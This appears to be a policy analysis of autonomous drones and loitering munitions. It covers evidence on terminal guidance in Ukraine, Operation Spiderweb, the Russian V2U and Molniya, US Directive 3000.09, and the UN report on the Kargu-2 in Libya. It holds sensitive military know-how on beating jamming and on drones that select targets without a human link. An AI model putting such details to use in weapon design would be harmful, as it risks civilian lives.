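According to CSIS's study, guidance over the last stretch of flight raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. A Ukrainian official gave Reuters an earlier set of figures in July 2024, as The Christian Science Monitor reported. Kirichenko (2025) published a third set in an article on the US Army War College's website in October 2025.

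| Source | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSIS, main finding | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews with several Ukrainian military organisations and companies; no number of sorties |
| CSIS, front-line operators | 10–15% for most missions; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | No figure | Interviews; no number of sorties |
| Official quoted by The Christian Science Monitor | 30–50% for most units; as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | One official's statement; the 80% was a prediction |
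| Kirichenko | 30–50% | About 80% | Presented as a result already achieved |

None of these is a controlled comparison, in which pilots of equal skill attack similar targets under similar jamming, some with the guidance and some without. Kirichenko's numbers match the official's from the year before, so they may be a forecast repeated as fact. Some of CSIS's interviewees worked for companies that sell the guidance.

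How much the guidance helps depends heavily on the pilot's skill. CSIS says that guided strikes are three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a rise in the success rate from 20% to 70% or 80%. A rise from 10% to 80% would be eightfold, but a highly skilled pilot who already succeeds half the time and rises to 70% becomes only 1.4 times as likely to succeed. The guidance probably helps new pilots most, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

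CSIS also says that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. If each drone independently succeeds with probability p, an army needs 1/p drones on average for one success. At a success rate of 70–80%, that is 1.25 to 1.4 drones. Needing eight or nine drones corresponds to a rate of 11–12.5%, which agrees with what the front-line operators said about most missions. The figures are consistent, but they come from the same round of interviews and may share the same errors.

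A larger uncertainty is which flights the 70–80% success rate includes. Suppose that jamming or gunfire stops 40 of every 100 drones before their pilots see a target. Guidance that starts at lock-on cannot help those 40, so even perfect guidance would give a success rate of 60% per launch. A rate of 70–80% is possible only if fewer drones are lost early, or if the interviewees counted only the drones that locked on. An army planning how many drones to buy needs the rate per launch.

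CSIS's profile of ZIR, a Ukrainian guidance kit, gives a precision of about 90 centimetres and says the kit can engage vehicles moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour. These look like manufacturer's claims, as CSIS describes no combat test that produced them. CSIS is more modest in its general description, where it says pilots expect a hit within a "reasonable impact radius". That is good enough for a tank or a trench but may miss the tank's weakest point.

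Still, the guidance very likely helps, since it removes a known cause of failure and both armies have adopted it in large numbers. Individual pilots also say it helps. In November 2025 one told Reuters that only the guidance had made it possible to hit a suspected Russian tank 20 kilometres away (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). But the 2026 reporting is better evidence of how widely armies use the guidance than of how often it works.

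The published rates also don't show how often targets were misidentified. If the object that looked like a tank had been a tractor, a pilot might still have counted the strike as a success. Under the law of armed conflict, how often drones hit the wrong thing matters at least as much as their hit rate.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used drones to attack four air bases in Russia: Olenya, Ivanovo, Dyagilevo and Belaya. *Source*, an article by Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, reported that 41 aircraft were lost and that the drones struck targets worth more than $7 billion. The SBU's list included strategic bombers, early-warning planes, transport aircraft and tankers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation*. The SBU said many were beyond repair and others would need long repairs. All these figures come from the side that carried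 out the attack.

Scripps News reported that civilian lorry drivers had unknowingly hauled trailers full of drones to roads near the bases. Hatches opened, and the drones flew out on preplanned courses.

The SBU had chosen the targets before launch. Its head, Vasyl Maliuk, later said that each operator received one specific aircraft to attack and a terrain model showing the buildings and the route, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

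An SBU source told Kyiv Post that the operators controlled the drones in real time from thousands of kilometres away. It is less clear how they kept a connection over that distance. The president of an Israeli counter-drone company told Scripps News that the lorries provided a stable link, but he was inferring this from outside the operation.

Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reported that the drones used open-source autopilot software, which kept them on their paths when pilots temporarily lost the signal. The defence publisher Janes judged that operators probably took manual control near the aircraft.

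In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes*, the SBU said that some drones lost the signal and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", and that the warhead then went off on contact with a "specifically designated target". The SBU did not say in that statement how many drones switched or how many of those hit their targets.

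As the SBU worded it, a drone without a signal continued towards the aircraft a person had assigned to it. The software may also have helped with the last few metres of the flight. Chatham House cites reports that developers trained it on old Russian planes in museums so that the drones would hit weak spots. Just Security says the drones could also identify and prioritise targets themselves. If they did this after losing the signal, a drone might have attacked a different bomber from the one its operator had been given.

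That would have mattered less here than almost anywhere else, because the targets were large, parked and in the open, so they could not move away while a drone was out of contact. Most objects the software might have mistaken for them were other military aircraft. Operation Spiderweb is therefore good evidence that drones can complete a planned attack after losing a link, but weak evidence that they could do so safely on a road with civilian traffic.

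### The V2U

The V2U is a propeller-driven Russian loitering munition with a warhead of about 3 kilograms. Its first known use in combat was in February 2025 in Ukraine's Sumy region, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who inspects recovered drones, estimated that Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day by mid-May.

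Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, HUR, reported on 9 June 2025 that its specialists had found in the drone a good camera, an American Nvidia computer module of the kind that can run image-recognition software, a solid-state drive, and a mobile network router with a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider. An operator could use the mobile connection to fly the drone by hand.

HUR also said that the V2U could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The parts are consistent with that claim but do not prove it, because a drone can use the same camera and computer to navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. HUR thought that the V2U did this too. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* said that the ability to find targets depended on whether the developers had trained the software effectively.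 In July 2026, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that there was still no independent confirmation.

Bondar reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile network, while those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. Nobody could have steered these later drones after launch, but they could have flown to coordinates entered beforehand, as many cruise missiles do. Bondar concludes from the missing modems, the on-board computer, Ukrainian analysis of the software and the drones' observed behaviour that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

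The best-known example of that behaviour is a strike in May 2025 on Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. By Beskrestnov's account, seven V2Us apparently detected a cluster of vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market. The drones formed a circle, using colours painted on their wings to identify one another, and then dived. Bondar takes the incident as a sign that the drones selected targets on their own and made decisions as a group, although she says the explanation of the wing colours is an inference.

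The date weakens this reading. The strike took place in May, and V2Us recovered in the following two months still carried modems. Unless the seven drones at Velykyi Burluk had no modems, a person could have seen the market on a screen and ordered the attack. Long War Journal suggests that if the targets were civilian and the drones did choose them, the software may have been unable to tell military from civilian vehicles. It also suggests that Russia may have programmed the software to attack civilian vehicles, since soldiers on both sides often drive them.

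### Drones without antennas in Zaporizhzhia

Evidence from drone software emerged in 2026. On 6 July, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation based on what Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators found in the wreckage of a Molniya drone from that attack and of others that had struck the city.

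The drones had cameras and Nvidia computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Its computer was not encrypted, so the investigators could view the terrain images it used to stay on course. They said they could also tell from its code which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise and attack. The code is more direct evidence of target selection than the lack of a modem.

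The Ukrainian experts believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that its software then picks an object there to hit, such as a propane tank. The older Molniya followed only what its operator had marked.

The account of the deaths calls for caution because the evidence comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the New York Times article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), that drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target. If so, it exploded there because it failed to avoid the wall, whatever object the software had chosen.

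CNN Brasil described these as the first deaths from a drone operated by AI, but a Ukrainian manufacturer had claimed earlier ones. In June, InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reported on a single test described by the head of the drone maker Aero Center. Quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a mode in which they would attack any target they detected in a set area. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers there, and observers concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. It is unknown how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots.

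Ukraine is also testing drones that select targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza describes both countries' work on such drones as experimental. The machine vision they use at scale still takes over only after an operator has chosen the target.

### Fibre-optic cable, better radios and relays

An army can counter jamming without letting software select targets. The clearest example is the fibre-optic drone, which unwinds a thin cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone, so there is no radio signal to jam or locate. Trees and hills do not block the cable's signal. As long as the cable holds, the pilot can watch the target and turn the drone away until the last moment.

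The cable adds weight, which leaves less room for explosives and shortens the flight, as Bondar points out. It can also snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range. Both armies still use cable-guided drones in large numbers. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) said they made up 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian ones, but gave no source for the figures.

Better radios are another option. A radio that changes frequency rapidly forces the jammer either to follow it or to spread its power over a wider band. Skydio, an American company, told CSIS that its older X2 drone did badly in Ukraine because it stayed on fixed frequencies, and that it designed the newer X10D to resist jamming. Shield AI, also American, showed its V-BAT reconnaissance drone to Ukrainian forces in 2024, first at a test range with seven powerful jammers running. The V-BAT then flew 95 kilometres into contested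 territory and sent back the coordinates of a Russian air-defence battery for a rocket strike. It also carried software for navigating without GPS, so the trial tested more than the radio. The V-BAT can fly for hours, which also makes it a very different product from a disposable FPV drone.

A relay drone can solve the problem of the horizon by flying high enough to be in view of both the pilot and the attacking drone and passing signals between them. CSIS notes that relays are not always available or reliable in battle. The enemy can also jam the relay's radio or shoot the relay down.

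An army can also do without the link for most of the flight and restore it for the attack. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that reportedly accounts for up to 80% of successful strikes on Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route by itself. CSIS reports that the final approach is mainly manual, even against targets more than 1,250 kilometres away. Ukrainian officials would not explain how the operators stay in contact at that distance. A force could attack a fixed target such as a refinery without any link by entering the coordinates before launch.

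The technical case for letting software select the target is strongest when the target is moving inside a wide jammed area, beyond the reach of a cable. A pilot may never see such a target, and coordinates taken before launch will soon be out of date.

A broader reason for removing the link is the shortage of pilots. None of these alternatives solves it, because a person still has to fly each drone to its target or at least find the target on a screen. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance for the last stretch of a drone's flight, told CSIS that it hopes pilots will eventually only have to launch a drone and set a point on the map. The drone would then find and bomb a target and fly home in radio silence. An army could launch many more such drones with the same number of people, but no one would look at the target before the drone bombed it.

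## Homing on a chosen target and choosing a target

A Ukrainian drone can still dive on a tank that its pilot has marked when jamming cuts the video a few hundred metres away. A Russian V2U without a modem may instead fly to a district and, if Ukrainian analysts are right, use software to choose a target there. Neither drone has a link when it explodes, and people often call both autonomous, but a person chose the Ukrainian drone's target.

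Whether a munition has a data link and who selects its target are separate questions. Weapons exist for all four combinations of answers.

| | An operator selects the target | The munition selects the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Data link during the attack** | Switchblade 600: the operator picks a target on video and can call off the strike | Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, as marketed: it can find and attack a target by itself while an operator watches and can step in |
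| **No data link during the attack** | Javelin: the gunner locks the missile on to one tank before firing | Harpy: the crew set an area and the kinds of radar signal to attack, and the munition finds a radar |

A Javelin gunner decides to attack while looking at the tank, but cannot stop the missile after firing it. The person supervising an Altius drone can stop an attack, but only after noticing that the drone has picked the wrong vehicle. Mistakes get harder to notice as that person supervises more drones.

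### Mines, fixed coordinates and defensive guns

A mine also detonates without a data link, and nobody has selected the particular ship or vehicle that triggers it. But most mines stay in place until a target comes to them, and they can remain dangerous for years, while a munition in flight runs out of fuel within minutes or hours. Separate treaties cover many mines, and US policy on autonomy in weapons excludes mines.

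A cruise missile sent to fixed coordinates attacks a place. If its target was a radar truck that has since driven away, the missile hits the empty road or whatever is there now. It does not choose between objects, so if it reaches the coordinates but hits the wrong thing, the mistake happened before launch.

Defensive guns on warships do select targets. An incoming missile may leave the crew only seconds to react, so the gun can detect it and open fire without waiting for an order. The crew supervise the gun and can switch it off. The gun stays on the ship and mostly shoots at other weapons. Larger air-defence systems such as the US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot have several modes with different degrees of autonomy, as Scharre (2023) notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

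### The definitions in US Directive 3000.09

According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the United States was the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is usually called Directive 3000.09 and took effect on 25 January 2023. It binds the department but not other agencies such as the CIA.

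The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Neither definition mentions a data link. The directive calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if an operator can step in and stop it, but still classifies it as autonomous.

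Semi-autonomous weapons may, by themselves, find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the final approach. If software finds six tanks and outlines them on a screen, the weapon is still semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which of them to attack.

The directive also classes fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch homing munitions as semi-autonomous if their users rely on certain tactics, techniques and procedures. These must "maximize the probability" that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its acquisition basket are ones an operator selected. An anti-ship missile crew might fire from closer range, check the area for merchant ships just before launch, or narrow the seeker's search.

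The directive gives no minimum probability, so its condition, read literally, depends on how hard the crew tried to raise the probability, however much risk remained. In the earlier example, when a crew fired from 75 kilometres without an update, the chance that the basket held no other vessel was only about 41%. If the crew had done everything possible to raise that figure, it could arguably meet the condition, even though the basket was more likely than not to contain somebody else's ship. If it could safely have fired from half the distance, where the chance was about 80%, it would not have maximised the probability. The law of armed conflict still applies to the remaining risk.

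The condition also applies only to the moment when the seeker switches on. The Exocets that hit Atlantic Conveyor may have followed chaff, discarded it and searched again. If so, they locked on to the container ship after that moment. Such a missile would probably still be semi-autonomous under the US definition, because that depends on what the weapon is intended to hit.

A semi-autonomous munition may choose among the members of a "specific target group". The 2012 directive used this phrase without defining it, which caused considerable confusion, according to Scharre, who led the working group that drafted that version. The 2023 directive defines it as a discrete group of potential targets, such as one tank formation or one flotilla of enemy ships. A whole class of targets does not qualify, nor does a specific type, such as "a particular model of tank or aircraft". Scharre considers this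 the most significant clarification in the new text.

An operator may send a missile against the nine tanks now parked in an orchard and let it pick one of them. If the operator instead sends the same missile to attack any T-72 in the valley, the missile selects the target and acts as an autonomous weapon.

### How the same missile can change class

Suppose US forces had a missile like the British Brimstone, which can search a box on the map for armoured vehicles. A surveillance drone is watching an enemy column, and the crew draw the box tightly around it, which makes the missile semi-autonomous. The next day, the crew draw a box of the same size around a wood where they think there may be tanks. The missile is now autonomous because nobody has selected a particular formation, although its hardware and software are the same.

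A weapon's class matters because most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

Before development, the officials must verify that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends, and that its design and planned use take account of the risks to anything that is not a target. The directive does not define "appropriate levels". According to Just Security, the US government said in 2016 that it had left the phrase vague on purpose because the right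 level varies with the situation.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. They still go through testing and a legal review, and the department has to document why they are exempt. Some supervised autonomous weapons are exempt too, mainly those that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming weapons and do not target people.

The 2012 version exempted such defensive weapons only if they were at a staffed base or on a crewed platform. Scharre notes that this gave people physical control, so they could, for example, shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 version also exempts weapons that an operator supervises remotely over a network. If jamming cuts that network, there may be nobody at the weapon to switch it off.

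A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". If the missile has a separate setting for attacking any armoured vehicle it finds, that setting should bring the whole weapon under review. The rule is harder to apply if the missile has a single setting, "search this box", which works equally well on a known column and on a wood that nobody has scouted. The officials who buy the missile can honestly declare that they intend it for known columns, but the crew who draw the box years later will decide whether it is used that way.

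The directive deals with this by telling commanders not to use weapons outside the exempt categories without specific approval. This may work well in a disciplined force, but an outsider could not tell from the missile whether a force was obeying the rule. The crew may also be relying on an hour-old report.

It is not known how often the senior review takes place. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. In January 2023, an official declined to say whether any had undergone it since, saying he could not comment on individual weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

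The review is not a ban either. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) complained that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a nonexistent US requirement to keep a "human in the loop".

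### The missing sentence about lost communications

Paragraph 4.c.(1) of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) covered semi-autonomous weapons on board unmanned platforms or integrated with them. It required designers to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not "autonomously select and engage" any target or specific target group that an authorised operator had not already selected.

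A drone that lost contact with its pilot would have met this rule if it kept diving on the tank the pilot had marked, but not if it went looking for a tank itself. The rule did not cover missiles fired from crewed ships or aircraft, and it was unclear from the text whether a loitering munition counted as an unmanned platform or only as a munition. Senior officials could also approve a weapon that did not meet the rule.

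The 2023 policy paragraphs do not repeat the sentence, and the directive has nothing equally specific elsewhere, but several more general provisions still apply when a link fails. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the intended time and area must break off or get further input from an operator, so without a link it must break off. A drone built to start selecting targets once it loses contact has an autonomous mode, so it needs the senior review.

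The 2012 and 2023 versions therefore have much the same effect on a drone deliberately built to hunt for targets after losing its link, since senior officials must approve it. They differ more over a drone that does this by accident. The 2012 rule required designers to prevent that particular behaviour. The 2023 exemption depends on how people intend the weapon to work, and it leaves accidents to the general provisions on testing and failure.

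The 2012 version of those provisions required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons would work as expected. The 2023 version requires only "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. But it also adds a stricter limit, because a weapon must now finish its attack within the geographic area its commander intended as well as within the intended time. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". The directive does not set a maximum area or time.

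No official explanation for dropping the sentence is known. The Department of Defense said the core of the directive was unchanged and gave general reasons for the update, such as advances in technology and changes in the security environment. Horowitz described the revisions as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and pointed to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, as Breaking Defense (2023) also reported.

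Human Rights Watch compared the two versions and recorded an official's reasons for several other changes. For example, the official said the drafters had removed the word "control" from one passage because it raised questions about how control differed from judgment. The comparison does not mention the sentence on lost communications. Neither does Scharre's line-by-line commentary, but he commented only on the changes he thought most significant.

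The drafters may have thought the new wording on autonomous modes made the old sentence unnecessary. This is a guess, but it would fit their statements that little had changed.

### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells the national security agencies to speed up their use of AI. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no updated directive had appeared publicly by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it.

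The definitions could soon matter for many more weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and robotic systems to reach its first operational stage by October 2027.

The memorandum may also make the data link more important than it was in the 2023 directive. The update has to be consistent with a policy under which all AI that the agencies adopt is "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". The memorandum does not make clear whether this applies to each munition after launch or to the weapon programme as a whole. If it applies to each munition, one that uses AI and has no link would be hard to classify as controllable. If it applies to the programme,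 the Pentagon could meet it by studying past strikes and correcting the software before the next ones.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would write the 2023 review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require the systems it covers to let operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. A munition without a link could be built to end its own attack, but it is hard to see how anyone could supervise it in flight. Its records would also normally be destroyed with it, unless it sent them back first.

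CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should look beyond the munition. Software now combines sensor data, proposes targets and helps decide when to strike, and CSIS wants the rules to treat that software as a weapon system in its own right. Suppose such software produces a list of coordinates, an officer approves all of them in a minute, and cruise missiles fly to them. The missiles don't select targets; under the directive, an operator has done that. Yet the software may have influenced what they hit more than a Harpy's seeker would have.

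### A tank formation that scatters

A Just Security article contains an imagined attack that tests the definition of a specific target group. Aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to look for cover. The question is whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

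The farther the tanks could have driven, the more likely the drones' search area is to contain unrelated tanks. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be 10 kilometres away when the drones take off, so they would have to search a circle of at least 314 square kilometres. If the tanks had driven to nearby cover for only five minutes at 20 kilometres an hour, the circle would be about 8.7 square kilometres. If unrelated tanks were placed at random, with an average of one for every 50 square kilometres, the large circle would contain about six on average, while the small one would have a 16% chance of containing any.

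There is a reasonable case for letting the search go ahead. The operator selected those particular tanks, and they are still the same tanks after they move apart. If no other tanks are nearby, a drone that attacks any tank it finds will attack only the ones the operator selected.

Once the formation has broken up, the drone's software can recognise a tank, or perhaps a model of tank, but not which formation it came from. In practice the order to attack those tanks becomes an order to attack any tank of that kind in the area, and under the directive a type of tank is not a specific target group. An unrelated tank could belong to another enemy unit and might be a lawful target that nobody had selected, or it could be one that friendly troops had captured.

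*Just Security* leaves the answer open but argues that such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice. That seems right for the large circle. The directive's condition for homing munitions is a sensible comparison for the small one, where the search is easier to defend if somebody has good evidence that the area contains no other tanks. The directive does not say that this condition extends to scattered formations, or how close together the members of a group must stay.

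A data link would remove most of the difficulty, because operators could look at each tank on video and select it again. Without one, the brigade has to decide before launch what the drones will do if the formation has gone. They could abort, search within a small radius for a few minutes, or search the whole area. Searching the whole area gives the best chance of destroying the tanks, but it also comes closest to letting the drones select their own targets.

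### Harpy and HARM

Harpy fits the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon fairly clearly when a crew launch it to attack any hostile radar in an area, because they have chosen only a type of target and may not know whether a radar is there. Harpy dates from the early 1990s, some twenty years before the Pentagon wrote its technical definition, but Just Security says that the munition arguably met it. Harpy is an Israeli weapon, so the US directive is used here only for comparison.

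The HARM, which also homes on radar signals, is normally semi-autonomous, because the crew select one radar before they fire. The crew whose missile hit Sofia had also selected a radar before firing.

A crew could also use a Harpy semi-autonomously. If they knew that the only radars in a valley were three operated by one air-defence battery, they could launch the munition against those three. It would still pick one of them itself, but from a group that people had selected. The longer it loitered, the weaker the case for calling this use semi-autonomous would become, because another radar might arrive.

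Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous is an unreliable guide to its danger. A Harpy with accurate signal data, over an area with few civilians, may be less likely to hit the wrong object than a semi-autonomous anti-ship missile fired at a selected ship in a busy strait, where the missile's radar may not be able to distinguish a warship from a tanker. But nobody has looked at the surroundings of a radar that the Harpy finds for itself. The classification shows whether a person chose the target, but the risk also depends on the seeker, the area, the time and the number of civilians nearby.

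### Switchblade and Altius

Engineers can give a weapon capabilities that its users do not permit. The earlier Switchblade 600s that could finish an attack after losing the data link were still semi-autonomous, because the operator had already picked the target.

The Altius can attack more independently. According to Just Security, the Altius 600 and 700 can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group through Lattice, Anduril's AI software. Anduril advertises teams of such drones under a single human operator. It has marketed the Altius with the operator "on the loop", meaning the drone can carry out the whole mission while a person supervises and may intervene. A drone used this way is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the directive.

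In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that once an Altius has identified a potential target, the operator must make the final decision to attack or abort. An Altius used this way is semi-autonomous. The evidence for this restriction is thin, since it is one statement by the head of the company that sells the drone, and it does not show how every customer uses the drone.

The restriction also depends on the link. If an Altius finds a target while jamming blocks contact with the operator, it has to give up the attack or wait until contact returns. A force that loses many drones this way will be tempted to let them attack without the operator's permission, which might require only a change of settings, depending on the design. Under the directive, a US force would first need a new senior approval, unless a previous one already covered that use or the deputy secretary waived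 the review.

In July 2026, *Just Security* wrote that there were no known reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous weapons for offensive use, but that the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so.

### The Red Cross and Chinese definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, adopted a different definition in 2021, under which an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates or launches the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape of a tank or the signal of a radar. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

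The US definition depends largely on what the operator selected and intended, while the ICRC's depends on what sets off the strike. The two definitions give the same result for the Javelin and the same result for the Harpy, but can differ for the cases in between. The right-hand column below applies the ICRC's wording to each case.

| Weapon and use | US directive | ICRC definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
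| Javelin locked on to one tank | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Anti-ship missile searching for one selected ship | Semi-autonomous, if procedures maximise the chance that only that ship is in the basket | Arguable: the crew chose a ship, but an echo triggers the attack |
| Missile picking one tank from a selected formation | Semi-autonomous | Probably autonomous: the crew do not know which tank it will hit |
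| Harpy searching for any hostile radar | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Defensive gun firing by itself under supervision | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |
| Mine | Excluded | Fits the wording |

The most important of these differences concerns the tank formation. Under the US definition, people have already made the decision that matters when they select the formation. The ICRC's wording gives more weight to what they still do not know, such as whether the missile will strike the tank at the edge of the field or the one beside a farmhouse. This matters to civilians near the farmhouse, although a crew could reduce the danger by drawing the search area to exclude the farmhouse.

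A data link does not affect whether a weapon is autonomous under either definition, but it does under the one China proposed in a 2018 paper for international talks in Geneva. China listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings in ways that go beyond human expectations.

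Under China's definition, a weapon that an operator could stop through a link is not a lethal autonomous weapon. A weapon without a link would also need the other characteristics to qualify. Harpy would not qualify, because it attacks only certain signals and follows criteria that its crew set beforehand. Even a V2U that chose its own targets would probably not qualify, because there is no public evidence that it learns in flight. A state could therefore support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons as China defines them and keep building drones that search for targets without any link to a person.

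## The 2021 United Nations report on the Kargu-2 in Libya

Four years before Ukrainian specialists took the V2U apart, a United Nations report described the Kargu-2 in similar terms, as a lethal autonomous weapon that needed no link to its operator. The description took up a few lines of the 548-page report. The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition with four rotors, built by the Turkish company STM, that explodes close to its target. After the report came out, news outlets around the world asked whether robots had begun to hunt people.

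### What the Panel of Experts wrote

The lines come from the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (S/2021/229), dated 8 March 2021. The panel's six experts monitored the arms embargo that the Security Council imposed on Libya in 2011. In April 2019, armed groups loyal to Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. Turkey sent the government weapons and military advisers. On 27 March 2020, the prime minister announced an offensive, and by early June the government's forces had pushed Haftar's away from the capital.

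In paragraph 63, the Panel wrote that the government's side had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It attributed these attacks to "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", and gave the Kargu-2 as an example of the autonomous systems, along with "other loitering munitions". It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with the operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

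Because the sentence says "or", it would be true even if the unmanned combat aerial vehicles had carried out every attack. These were mainly Bayraktar TB2s, larger drones that crews fly by remote control. "Without requiring" describes what a munition can do, and a munition that doesn't need a link may still have been using one. Only the word "find" implies that the munition selected the target itself, since a drone diving on a tank its pilot has marked doesn't need a link either.

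It is also unclear which munitions the Panel was describing. Its table of weapons sent to the government's side lists a Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for radars, dated 6 April 2020 with no supplier named. Haftar's forces depended on Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, which have radars. "Fire, forget and find" fits a Harpy exactly, so the phrase may refer partly to that weapon, although the Panel named only the Kargu-2 in describing the munitions.

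### Evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and saw combat

The Kargu-2's presence in Libya is well supported. The Panel said it identified the drone's transfer on 27 May 2020, held Turkey responsible, and included a one-page infographic on the drone in annex 30. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* also reported that Kargu-2 remnants had been found in the country.

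The best evidence that anyone used the Kargu-2 in Libya is an Al-Monitor (2021) report in which military sources in Turkey said that forces had used it more than once. The sources were anonymous, but they had little reason to invent this, since sending the drones to Libya broke the UN arms embargo.

The Panel gave no date, place or number of drones for any Kargu-2 attack, and it did not identify the operators. It gave only the date the offensive began and said that convoys were hunted later, so the attacks could have happened at any time that spring. Many news reports placed them in March 2020.

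### Evidence for the autonomous mode

The Panel gave no specific source for its statement about how the weapons were programmed. Aviation Week reported in *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential source, but that footnote follows a later sentence, about a Turkish system that jammed Haftar's drones. Another footnote lists sources for the whole discussion of how the war developed: confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two think-tank publications, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. A soldier who had set up the drones may have told the Panel about the programming, or the Panel may have inferred it from STM's advertising.

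The Panel offered no evidence about the Kargu-2's mode comparable to its evidence that the cargo ship Bana had carried Turkish weapons to Tripoli. For the Bana, it cited written testimony from three crew members, photographs taken on board, a fuel receipt from the port and gaps in the ship's tracking signal. One likely reason for the difference is that the drone's mode had no bearing on the embargo. Turkey had broken it by sending the drone, whether an operator or the drone itself chose the targets.

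The Panel said that it relied on corroborated evidence, which gives some weight even to a statement it did not explain. But it travelled to Libya only in late November 2020, months after the fighting around Tripoli. Turkey was also one of three states that either did not answer the Panel's questions about arms supplies or answered without detail.

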